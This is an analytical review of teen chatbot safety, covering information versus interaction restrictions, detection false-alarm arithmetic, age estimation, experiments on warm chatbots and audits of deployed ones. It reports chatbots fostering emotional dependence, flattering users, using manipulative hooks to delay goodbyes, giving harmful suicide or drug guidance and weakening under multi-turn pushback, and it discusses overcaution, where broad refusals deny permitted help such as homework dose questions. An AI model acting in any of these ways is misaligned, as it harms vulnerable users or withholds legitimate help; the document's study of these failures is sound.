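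OpenAI does escalate some cases. Full-time employees review flagged content before anyone notifies a linked parent, and Jonas said they aim to do so within an hour. The triggers include possible self-harm and, since August, possible eating disorders. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* notes that a teenager can disconnect the accounts, but the parent will be notified.

An *ended session* stops the exchange. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end conversations in rare cases of persistent abuse, but instructed them not to use it when somebody might be at imminent risk. OpenAI's sample reply to a frightened man who believes aircraft are stealing his thoughts also tells him that they should keep talking. Adam Raine's parents, by contrast, asked the court to require that conversations about suicide methods end automatically, although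 ending a conversation with a user who has come to rely on a chatbot might itself breach a duty. Parents who set quiet hours for the night also prevent a teenager in distress from using ChatGPT at one in the morning.

### One teenager, three requests

Suppose the 15-year-old is doing a homework assignment and asks a chatbot for the safe dose of a common painkiller. Later she asks, "Are you my friend?" That evening she tells it that she has stopped eating lunch and can't talk to anyone at home. The next day she opens the app and writes, "It happened again."

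The table gives plausible replies under three designs. The information restriction is strict and covers all medicine doses for minors. Under the combined rule, the chatbot must withhold dangerous details from users who show signs of risk, must not claim friendship or feeling, and may use earlier disclosures only to protect the user.

| Request | Information restriction | New York's clauses | Combined rule |
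|---|---|---|---|
| Safe dose, for homework | Declines to discuss doses and suggests asking a pharmacist. | Gives the guidance printed on the packet, without using anything she said in earlier sessions. | Gives the packet guidance. If she has recently talked about hurting herself, it gives no figure, asks whether she is safe and urges her to tell an adult now. |
| "Are you my friend?" | "Of course I am! I'm always here for you." | "No, I'm a computer program. I can help with questions or schoolwork." | "No, I'm a computer program. Has something happened today? Is there someone you'd like to tell?" |
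| "It happened again" | "I've been thinking about you all day. Was it lunch again?" | "I'm not sure what you mean. What happened?" | "Yesterday you said you'd stopped eating lunch. Have you eaten today? Who could you tell this afternoon?" |

Under the strict information restriction, a model would wrongly refuse the homework question. The safe dose is printed on the packet, and people who know it are less likely to take too much by accident. A milder version would allow the packet guidance and withhold only information about harmful amounts. But if the model judged each request separately, it would give a student the same answer as a girl who had talked about self-harm the day before.

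New York's law makes those two users hard to distinguish, because the chatbot can't use what the second girl said the day before. A cautious company could avoid this problem by having its chatbot refuse to discuss doses with any minor. The chatbot would then give the same answer as one under the strict information restriction, and it still wouldn't help with the homework.

An information restriction does not affect the reply about friendship. Under New York's clauses, the chatbot answers truthfully but may not be able to ask why she wanted to know. She has not mentioned any feelings, so an operator might treat a question about loneliness as an unsolicited question about her emotions. The combined rule permits a short question that directs her towards another person, though the reply will seem a little earnest if she was joking.

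The next day, the information restriction allows the chatbot to claim falsely that it has been thinking about her. New York's clauses prevent that claim, but they also leave the chatbot without the context to tell what "it" refers to. She has to tell the story again, and some teenagers would close the app instead. Supporters of the memory clause could answer that a chatbot that forgets is less tempting to confide in, and that she may turn to a person sooner. That may be true for many teenagers, but it is a risky assumption about a girl who has said she can't talk to anyone at home.

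The combined rule has drawbacks too. The company has to store her disclosures and build a system that decides which of them concern her safety. Being remembered may feel like friendship, however plainly the chatbot describes itself. The reply that mentions yesterday's lunch would appear to breach New York's memory clause, so a company could not lawfully adopt the combined rule there from January without an amendment.

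### Why a relationship is harder to refuse

An information rule can be applied to a specific request. If a girl asks for a dose, the model or a filter can check the answer before she reads it. An interaction rule rarely has such a request to act on, because users don't ask a chatbot to make them dependent on it. A question as direct as "Are you my friend?" is unusual, and a model could answer no every time while still acting like a friend in the rest of its replies.

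Much of that behaviour is tone. OpenAI records that it made the default personality more conversational in January 2026, made replies more measured in February, and cut back what it calls teaser-style phrasing, such as "If you want…", in March. When every reply ends with such a phrase, a lonely user has a reason to continue, but a reviewer who read any single reply would find the phrase merely courteous. Users can also adjust ChatGPT's warmth, so there is no single tone for a rule to describe.

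Memory raises a different problem, because a rule has to specify what the chatbot may remember, for how long and for what purpose. New York's law specifies only the first two. The false claim of having thought about her and the question about whether she had eaten relied on the same stored fact but differed in purpose.

OpenAI looks for signs that a user is exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. A transcript can show the attachment, but it may not show what the user is giving up. The time a user spends with the model is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because a boy who writes for two hours every night may have spent the day with friends, while another who writes for ten minutes may have spoken to nobody else.

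Companies can respond by listing forbidden cues, as OpenAI does for teenagers, but such a list omits constant agreement, as does Hinduja's list of prohibited acts. A broad standard such as "Respect real-world ties" would cover constant agreement that isolates the user, but reviewers may disagree about whether a given reply meets the standard.

Such disagreement extends beyond relationships. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If they disagree about a dangerous detail, the company can leave it out, but every reply has a tone, and a user in distress may read a formal tone as rejection.

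### The arithmetic of detection

The combined rule, banners and parental alerts all depend on noticing that a user is at risk. They have the same false-alarm problem as a duty to warn the police, and OpenAI's figures help to show how large that problem is.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Its separate figure for messages, 0.05%, also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Secondary sources have confused the two measures. Fraser and colleagues describe the 0.15% as a share of interactions, and heise online's *ChatGPT* describes it as a share of weekly conversations.

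With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. Each of them had at least one conversation about suicide, so Fraser and colleagues' conclusion that ChatGPT has more than a million such conversations each week still holds despite the mistake.

Suppose that 1,500 of 1,000,000 users (0.15%) are in crisis, and that a detector flags 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
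|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The detector misses only 75 people in crisis, but just one flag in eight is correct.

The detector flags about seven people who are not in crisis for every one who is. A response to a flag is therefore worthwhile only if it helps each person in crisis at least seven times as much as it harms each person flagged by mistake. A helpline banner could easily pass that test, since a novelist who sees one needlessly loses a second or two. A gentle question about whether the user is safe could pass too.

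Ending the conversation is much harder to justify. The 9,985 would include nurses, students writing about *Hamlet* and people mourning a relative, and all of them would lose the help they came for. The 1,425 people the safeguard is meant to protect might also be worse off if they had nobody else to talk to, and a more accurate detector would not prevent that harm.

Applying a narrow block on information by mistake does little damage, because few of the 9,985 need details whose main use is self-injury. A company can also withhold such details from everyone, without first working out who is in crisis. Broad refusals, such as declining to discuss medicine or grief, do more damage than a narrow block when most flags are wrong.

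Checking single messages makes the problem worse. If 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, the same detector would flag 475 of every million messages correctly and 9,995 wrongly, so about one flag in 22 would be right. False alarms also accumulate over repeated checks. If errors were independent from week to week, a user who was never in crisis would have a 41% chance of at least one in a year. In practice, the errors would cluster on people such as crime writers, who would see the banner repeatedly.

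The 1% false-alarm rate is an assumption, and probably a pessimistic one. A detector with that rate would flag 1.14% of users, more than seven times OpenAI's estimate of how many show explicit signs, so the company must use a more precise system or correct its count for false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector would wrongly flag about 1,000 people and 59% of its flags would be right, which is still a weak basis for locking somebody out.

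Human review can raise the accuracy further, but spending five minutes on each of the 11,410 flagged users would take about 950 hours a week, or 24 full-time staff for every million users. Reviewing alerts by hand is more practical for OpenAI's parental alerts, which involve only linked teenagers in a limited set of high-risk situations.

Both the teenager and the parent have to agree to link their accounts, and this may limit alerts more than the detector's errors do. Suppose 30% of teenagers in crisis have a linked parent, the detector flags 95% of those teenagers, and reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags. About 26 in every 100 teenagers in crisis would set off an alert. With a perfect detector and perfect reviewers, the number would rise only to 30.

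### When the age estimate is wrong

ChatGPT's teen rules protect only the teenagers OpenAI identifies. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that the company acknowledges its automated systems can make mistakes. As of August 2026, OpenAI had not published how accurate its age model was in testing, according to The Next Web.

Suppose 100,000 of a million users are under 18, and the model correctly identifies 90% of them but misclassifies 5% of adults as minors. The teen version would then have 90,000 teenagers and 45,000 adults, and the adult version would have 10,000 teenagers. OpenAI treats uncertain cases as minors, which leaves fewer teenagers in the adult version but puts more adults in the teen version.

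How much a misclassified adult loses depends on the kind of restriction. One who wants to write a violent novel or a love scene will quickly run into the information restrictions and has a reason to prove her age. One who uses ChatGPT to plan meals may never notice an interaction restriction that keeps it from calling itself her friend. But a lonely man who valued its warmth would notice, and would have to verify his age to get it back.

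When ChatGPT fails to identify a user as a teenager, it applies the adult rules. These still include the root rules on self-harm and real-world ties, but not the specific ban on calling itself a friend. Anthropic's age restriction can fail in the same way. A 15-year-old who never mentions her age may keep using Claude, which treats her as an adult because Anthropic has no teen version to move her into. As a company's age estimates miss more teenagers, more of its young users depend on the rules it applies to everyone.

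## Controlled experiments on relational chatbots

OpenAI's rule that ChatGPT shouldn't call itself a teenager's friend rests on the assumption that friendly wording changes how a teenager regards a chatbot. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested this in *I am here for you* with 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Everyone read two conversations in which a pupil tells a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In the relational version, the chatbot says that it cares, that it is always there to listen and that it is proud of the pupil. In the transparent version, it mentions that AI has no feelings and talks about what many students experience. Both versions encourage the pupil to raise the matter with the group, and they are almost the same length.

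The adolescents rated each chatbot on five-point scales. The largest effect was on emotional closeness, where the relational chatbot averaged 3.62 and the transparent one 2.83. The adolescents also found the relational chatbot more likeable, more human-like and more trustworthy. The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant, so Kim and colleagues conclude that a chatbot can drop relational language and still seem as helpful. Their data support this only weakly, because the relational chatbot scored 4.29 for helpfulness and the transparent one 3.88, a wider gap than the statistically significant one for trust.

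About two-thirds of the adolescents who expressed a view preferred the relational chatbot, and 14% preferred the transparent one. Parents were more cautious, but 53% chose the relational chatbot for their child.

The adolescents who preferred the relational style had worse family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent style. Their family relationships averaged 46.6 on a scale where the average child scores 50, against 51.9 in the other group. Parent-reported depressive symptoms did not differ significantly. The differences are modest, both groups were mostly healthy, and the results don't show that a poor home life causes the preference. But they suggest that adolescents with worse family relationships are more likely than their peers to want the style that a restriction would remove, and perhaps more likely to come to rely on it.

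### Warmth in measured doses

Attachment to a chatbot may take weeks to form, much longer than the minute or two it takes to read a transcript. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a longer test for the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In it, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

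The researchers controlled the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. They used five settings. At −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, at 0 it was unmodified, and at +1 it joked, claimed feelings and described experiences it had never had. Users could not easily change the steered model's style by asking. In a separate check, models given their style through written instructions changed much more when a user asked them to. If a company restricts interaction only through system instructions, the restriction may therefore weaken when a lonely user asks for more warmth.

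The trial also randomised conversation topic and chatbot memory. Half the participants discussed personal and emotional matters, while the rest debated UK policy. Half had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, while the rest had one that started afresh each day. The table compares the effects of style and topic. The first seven rows give differences on scales from 0 to 100, and the last gives a difference measured in standard deviations (SD), which describe how widely people's scores vary.

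| Outcome | Relational style compared with formal | Personal topics compared with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | No significant difference |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | No significant difference | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with disclosing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |
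| Emotional health after a month | No significant difference | −0.06 SD |

The helpfulness result suggests that a chatbot can be useful without seeming to care, and it is stronger evidence for this than Kim and colleagues' result. The estimated difference in helpfulness was 0.2 points on the 100-point scale, give or take about two points.

Relational style had no detectable effect on emotional health, with a margin of error of only 0.05 SD. Removing warmth would therefore have changed the average participant's well-being very little over the month, for better or worse. But it could still have helped some participants and harmed others, and the participants were a cross-section of the adult population, not people in crisis.

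The appeal of the relational chatbots faded. Participants found them 11 points more engaging than the formal ones in the first conversation, but only about four points more engaging by the twentieth, partly because people had warmed to the formal chatbots. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose over the same period, and faster with the relational chatbots. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in addiction research, where people keep wanting something that they like less and less. They found it in 23% of participants. They estimate that there is one additional case for every 23 people given a relational chatbot instead of a formal one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also personal.

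They call that pattern a sign of dependency, which goes further than their evidence supports. They measured sadness with a single question, and it rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. But participants could also choose to spend extra time saying goodbye at the end of the study, and 44% did. People who had talked to the chatbot for a month were twice as likely to do so as people in a separate study who had talked to it once.

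Attachment peaked at the moderate warmth setting of +0.5 and was lower at +1, where the chatbot may have seemed false. A rule that merely toned down an effusive companion could therefore make users more attached to it. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and placed the typical 2025 model at about +0.3, not far below the peak. A developer would probably have to make such a model noticeably plainer to reduce attachment much. However, 16% of participants who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

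### Topics, voices and memory

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, what people talked about affected their reliance more than how the chatbot talked to them. Part of that difference comes from the questions used to measure reliance. Participants were asked, for example, whether they wished they could discuss problems or decisions with the chatbot between sessions, and someone who has spent the week discussing problems is more likely to say yes. The result also doesn't support restricting information, because the researchers assigned conversation topics and withheld no facts. A safeguard based on this result would stop a chatbot from discussing a user's feelings at all, which few people on either side of the debate want.

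*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports another four-week trial, which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran with 981 participants. The researchers varied whether people used ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether their daily conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Neither factor had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Giving a chatbot an engaging voice is about as direct a way as a company has to make it more sociable, so the null result is evidence against the idea that any human-like feature quickly harms the average user.

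Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. The researchers did not randomise how much people used it, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have talked for longer.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result from the same trial. At the start and end, the researchers asked participants whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. In the group assigned personal conversations, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. The open-ended group moved in the same direction, by 5.4% and 9.5%, while the non-personal group hardly changed. Familiarity with ChatGPT can't easily explain that difference, because all three groups used it daily. But the article gives no significance test for the comparison between groups,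 and a stated preference doesn't show whom people later turned to.

Shi and colleagues conclude that regulators should look beyond companion apps, since participants were using an ordinary assistant that nobody had instructed to be supportive. They also want to limit memory between sessions in emotional conversations, arguing that memory speeds up attachment.

Kirk and colleagues' results give that cap little support. Participants noticed the memory, scoring the chatbot 84 out of 100 for remembering them, compared with 33 without it. But memory did not change how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot, or affect their emotional or social health. It moved their view of the chatbot from tool towards friend by three points, while a relational style moved it by more than 14. Even relational chatbots without memory gave people the impression of being remembered.

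The feeling of intimacy that New York's memory clause is meant to reduce seems to come mostly from the chatbot's manner, which weakens the case for the clause. The evidence is limited, though, because 20 short conversations give a chatbot far less to remember than a year of confiding in it would.

### Messages that delay a goodbye

A rule about how chatbots answer goodbyes is easier to write than most interaction restrictions because a goodbye is a specific message. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports experiments on manipulative replies that commercial companion apps had given to departing users.

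In the first experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie wished the control group a calm and peaceful day, and sent each of the other five groups a different manipulative reply. All participants were then free to leave. The table gives the average results for the control group and for four of the five manipulative replies.

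| Jessie's reply | Extra seconds spent | Extra messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 |
| Role-plays grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages that the replies drew. Enjoyment was not why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to go. Many kept writing out of politeness.

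A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on an established bond. In a third, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges without taking part. They rated the hook as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but were no more inclined to stop using the app or warn others about it. The most effective tactic was therefore among the least likely to provoke complaints, so a regulator that relied on complaints might never learn of it.

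The hook also makes no claim of friendship or feeling, so a list of forbidden emotional cues would not cover it. Hinduja's proposed ban on discouraging users from leaving would fit better. The hook resembles the teaser endings that OpenAI cut back in ChatGPT in March 2026. In the experiment, the hook added only a small amount of conversation, less than a minute and a half, and De Freitas and colleagues did not test what happens when a companion uses one every night.

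### Separating flattery from warmth

New York bans flattery and claims of human feeling in separate clauses, but experimenters have trouble testing one without the other. Before their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues gave their steered model a standard test of sycophancy. Its average score rose steadily from 37% at the coldest setting tested to 89% at the warmest, though the trial itself used only settings between those extremes. People who received a warmer chatbot probably also received one that agreed with them more, and the trial can't show whether the warmth or the agreement made them attached.

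The study in *Science* that ITIF cites deals with flattery more directly, but a preference for sycophantic models doesn't show how months of agreement affect someone's judgement or relationships.

An experiment could separate the effects of warmth and agreement by adding a warm chatbot that disagrees when the user is wrong and a formal one that always agrees. If agreement causes the harm in cases like Stein-Erik Soelberg's, a formal chatbot that confirms a user's delusion is as dangerous as an affectionate one, and banning chatbots from declaring friendship would not have helped him.

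### Comfort tonight and dependence later

Some experiments have found benefits. In earlier work, De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions can relieve loneliness, mainly because users feel heard. In one of their studies, 314 participants talked with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites other research in which structured mental health programmes using conversational AI reduced anxiety, especially among people who were lonely or had little support. Kirk and colleagues also found that relational chatbots left people in a slightly better mood than formal ones (2.5 points out of 100), though this advantage shrank over the month.

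Longer trials have not found that the relief accumulates. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared people who talked with a companion chatbot with a control group and found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. The 183 participants spent 21 days either chatting or playing word games, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which also reports that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot four weeks later. This gives some reason to doubt that companions are inherently addictive. However, with about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or more, so it may have missed a modest benefit or harm.

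A chatbot can relieve a user's loneliness in the short term and still make her dependent on it over time. Suppose the 15-year-old rates her evening loneliness at seven out of ten, and an hour with a chatbot lowers it to five. She gets this relief every night, but it also removes her reason to text a friend. After three months, her friends have stopped expecting to hear from her, and her loneliness starts each evening at eight out of ten. A study that measured her loneliness only before and after one conversation would show a benefit but miss the increase over three months.

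If a user had no friend to text, an hour with the chatbot would not replace contact with friends, and she might be better off. A trial that mixed users who had a friend to text with users who didn't would find an average effect close to zero.

No trial described here has followed anyone through that whole sequence. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* describes research in which lonely people turned to AI companions and then drifted further from their offline relationships, and *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through reduced contact with people. These findings fit the story about the girl, but they would also appear if people whose friendships were already failing turned to chatbots.

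### The missing comparison

Most of these experiments studied adults, none of the chatbot trials lasted much longer than a month, and most outcomes were participants' ratings of their own feelings. Very few participants can have been in crisis. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm during any conversation, and they used it only to report technical problems.

None of these experiments compared restricting interaction with restricting information. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that researchers had evaluated few of the safeguards they discussed. The evaluations often measured technical performance, such as a filter's accuracy, rather than whether the safeguard protected anyone. The review covered computing conferences and journals, so it would have missed trials published in medical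 or psychology journals.

A direct comparison would randomly assign teenagers to four versions of the same chatbot. The table shows how each version might answer a girl who asks whether skipping lunch is bad for her.

| | Narrow information rule | Broad information rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Relational style** | Explains the effects on growth and concentration, and says it cares about her and is always there. | Declines to discuss eating, suggests the school nurse, and says it cares about her and is always there. |
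| **Plain style** | Explains the effects on growth and concentration, and asks which adult she could tell. | Declines to discuss eating and suggests the school nurse. |

All four versions would withhold details of self-harm methods and follow the same crisis protocol, because no ethics board would let researchers give children such details. The trial could show whether broad refusals help or harm, and whether a plain style does more good than either information rule. It could not, therefore, show how many lives are saved by withholding method details, which is the narrowest and best-justified information restriction. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as comparisons of outcomes before and after a company tightens its rules.

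The trial should last at least six months and measure how teenagers feel and what they do, including whether they tell an adult about a serious worry. If 30% did so with one style and 36% with the other, about 1,900 participants would give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Rarer outcomes would require larger samples. If a restriction cut the share of teenagers needing hospital treatment for self-harm from 2% to 1.5%, the researchers would need about 22,000 participants for the same chance of detecting it. Finding out whether the two restrictions work better together than separately could take four times as many.

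Consent is a harder problem than sample size. Researchers normally need a parent's permission to study a minor, as Kim and colleagues did, and in their study the adolescents most drawn to the relational style had the worst family relationships. A teenager who can't talk to anyone at home is unlikely to ask a parent to sign a form about their conversations with a chatbot. The trial would therefore tend to recruit teenagers with supportive parents and miss many of those the safeguard is meant to protect. An ethics board can sometimes waive parental consent, but it would hesitate to do so for a study that involves teenagers forming an attachment to software.

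Researchers would also have to act on any suicidal message they read. That is right for the child, but it would give every group closer human attention than ordinary users get, which would probably shrink the differences between the chatbots' effects. From January 2027, offering the relational version to minors in New York would probably also breach the state's law.

Some of these obstacles are smaller if researchers remove features instead of adding them. They could recruit teenagers who already use a relational chatbot and switch a randomly chosen half to a plainer version. They could give notice and phase in the change, since an abrupt one can hurt users who are attached to the chatbot. Nobody would face a new risk. An independent board could stop the trial if either group began to do worse.

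A company could also randomise the timing of a change it already plans to make. OpenAI could have introduced its August 2026 teen rules to a randomly chosen half of eligible accounts three months before the rest, then compared how often the two groups set off confirmed self-harm alerts, talked late at night or mentioned having told an adult. The teenagers who waited would have kept their existing protections, but a company that expects its new rules to prevent harm would have to justify delaying them for half of its teenage users.

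## Tests of how deployed chatbots respond

In an audit, a tester or a second AI model plays the user, and researchers score the chatbot's replies. This lets them study situations that would be too dangerous to test with real users, such as giving a suicidal 15-year-old a riskier chatbot. They can also repeat one message hundreds of times and send the same messages to competing products.

### Dangerous questions, one at a time

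Ryan McBain of RAND, a US research organisation, led the study in which clinicians graded questions about suicide by risk. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* identifies the models as ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and says ChatGPT and Claude answered every very-low-risk question. The chatbots withheld direct answers to the riskiest questions, but did so much less often for high-risk questions, the next level down. 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide, new study finds* reports that ChatGPT answered these directly 78% of the time.

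The Center for Countering Digital Hate got a worse result from ChatGPT the same summer, when it judged more than half of the replies harmful. For its report *Fake friend* (2025), researchers opened accounts as three 13-year-olds and held conversations of up to two hours, guided by a list of set prompts. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of these exchanges and found that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity and then gave a detailed, personalised plan for it (PBS, *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, 2025).

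The two results are compatible. McBain's team counted direct answers to fixed questions about suicide, while CCDH counted any reply it considered harmful and also covered drugs and eating disorders. Companies have since replaced the models tested in both studies.

### Telling the chatbot that the user is a teenager

Newer audits simulate whole conversations. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, one AI model played a teenager for up to 20 exchanges, and another scored the chatbots' replies against 22 criteria.

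The chatbot had no added instructions in half of the conversations, and in the other half it had a prompt based on OpenAI's published principles for under-18s. The prompt gave the user's age and told the chatbot to refuse harmful requests, avoid romantic role play and emotional dependence, and encourage support from trusted people.

| Failure | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
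| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing a romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Responding poorly to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Responding poorly to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

A short instruction greatly reduced the failures it named, whether they concerned information or interaction. This is evidence against the claim that nobody can write a workable rule about relationships. The instruction did not improve responses to the teenager who only hinted at suicide, because the chatbot had to understand the hint before it could follow the instruction.

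The improvement on dependence is smaller than the drop in failures suggests, because many replies moved only from failing the criterion to partly meeting it. The share that fully met it rose from roughly 4% to 18%. The failure rates look high partly because Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario.

The researchers also read the reasoning that some chatbots write before replying. When the reasoning missed a risk, 66% of the replies failed. When it identified the risk but didn't plan every step the criterion required, 58% failed. When it identified the risk and planned every step, 14% failed. Better risk detection would therefore achieve little unless the chatbot also planned how to respond.

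### Companion apps and general assistants

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the public versions of six products, including the instructions and filters that a consumer app adds. Most audits miss these because they connect to a model through its developer interface. The study tested three Character.AI characters separately, for a total of eight chatbots. An AI model played six people, from a teenage girl to an elderly widow, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. Each chatbot had 120 conversations of 20 turns.

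Another AI model flagged nine harmful behaviours. Most concern interaction, such as validating a harmful belief, replacing professional care or displacing human contact. One of the nine is giving harmful instructions.

| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
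| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Grok's result shows that a general assistant can perform as badly as a companion chatbot. It fully recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations and still produced harmful replies in most of them. A law that covered only products sold as companions would not cover Grok. Character.AI has ended open-ended chat for minors, so its results apply mainly to adults and to children who get past its age checks.

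When the user was planning suicide, the companion apps glorified suicide, moved the user towards acting, or gave harmful instructions in 71% of conversations. The instructions rarely appeared without the glorification. Blocking only the instructions would have removed the most dangerous sentences, but the chatbot would still have expressed approval of the plan.

The ranking at the bottom of the table needs some caution, because the same company made the judge, GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but Liao and colleagues don't report experts checking the judge's scores.

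Older tests also found that companion chatbots performed poorly. Saha and colleagues cite research in which the chatbots responded inappropriately to nearly 80% of simulated teenage crises and directed the user to relevant support in only 10%. Common Sense Media also assessed AI companions in 2025, and Mock and colleagues cite its work as evidence that chatbots may miss a crisis.

Ordinary assistants also encourage attachment. *INTIMA* tested four models from 2025 with 368 single messages based on Reddit users' accounts of AI companionship. All four reinforced companionship more often than they maintained boundaries, though they seldom presented themselves as better than people.

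Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten newer models in conversations of up to six turns. They ran 60 conversations for each behaviour, half with a simulated teenager and half with an adult. By their published rates, the models avoided excessive flattery in 22 of 60 conversations, avoided encouraging isolation in 14 of 60, and avoided pet names in eight of 60. They avoided inviting the user to continue or come back in only one of 60.

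These models did far worse on isolation than the older ones in *INTIMA*, perhaps partly because the simulated user in their test kept pressing for a bad reply. The rates therefore show how often a persistent user can get bad replies, which may be much more often than most users do. The models also claimed to have thoughts or feelings about teenagers more often than about adults, but the gap of ten percentage points comes from only three conversations in 30, too few to show that teenagers get worse treatment.

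### After the first reply

A chatbot that handles a single message well may still fail later for two separate reasons. The first is repetition. If each reply has a constant 1% chance of being harmful, a test of one message will probably find nothing wrong, but the chance of at least one harmful reply over 100 replies is 63%.

The safeguard may also weaken over a long conversation. OpenAI has acknowledged this, and the GPT-4o test scores that Adam Raine's parents cite are consistent with it.

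In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third. Its conversations were adversarial, though, and later messages in such tests may contain more harmful requests.

Mock and colleagues avoided that problem by copying a conversation at the moment when the chatbot set a limit, then continuing each copy with a different reply from the teenager. When the teenager pushed back instead of accepting the limit, failures rose by 11.9 percentage points on substance misuse, 9.7 on medication advice and 8.8 on emotional dependence. Pressure therefore weakened restrictions on both information and interaction. With the teen prompt, an instruction given at the start, the rise on substance misuse shrank to 4.0 points.

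A user can weaken a chatbot's correct answer without being hostile. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that models became less firm in a correct medical view when a user kept raising other possibilities. An anxious girl who asks five times whether she might be fine without eating could have the same effect.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that a model's safety on the first turn did not reliably predict how it behaved on later turns.

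*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* reports 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each recommendation of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

The 17 chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7% of the conversations, but they differed in how long they kept recommending it after the user declined. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten. In each of the five product lines where the researchers could compare two versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

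Chatbots that stopped suggesting that users turn to other people were much more likely to present themselves as the user's support. So when the crisis protocol failed, the chatbot tended to give the kind of reply that an interaction restriction would forbid. Repeating the referral did not guarantee good care. The Claude models rarely repeated it, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral but almost never asked about safety once the subject changed. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. Nobody has tested whether repeating the referral or asking about safety leads more people to get help.

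### Refusing too much

A chatbot that refuses everything would score well on many of these tests. Auditors have measured unnecessary refusals much less often, and the rates they report are hard to separate from those of other failures.

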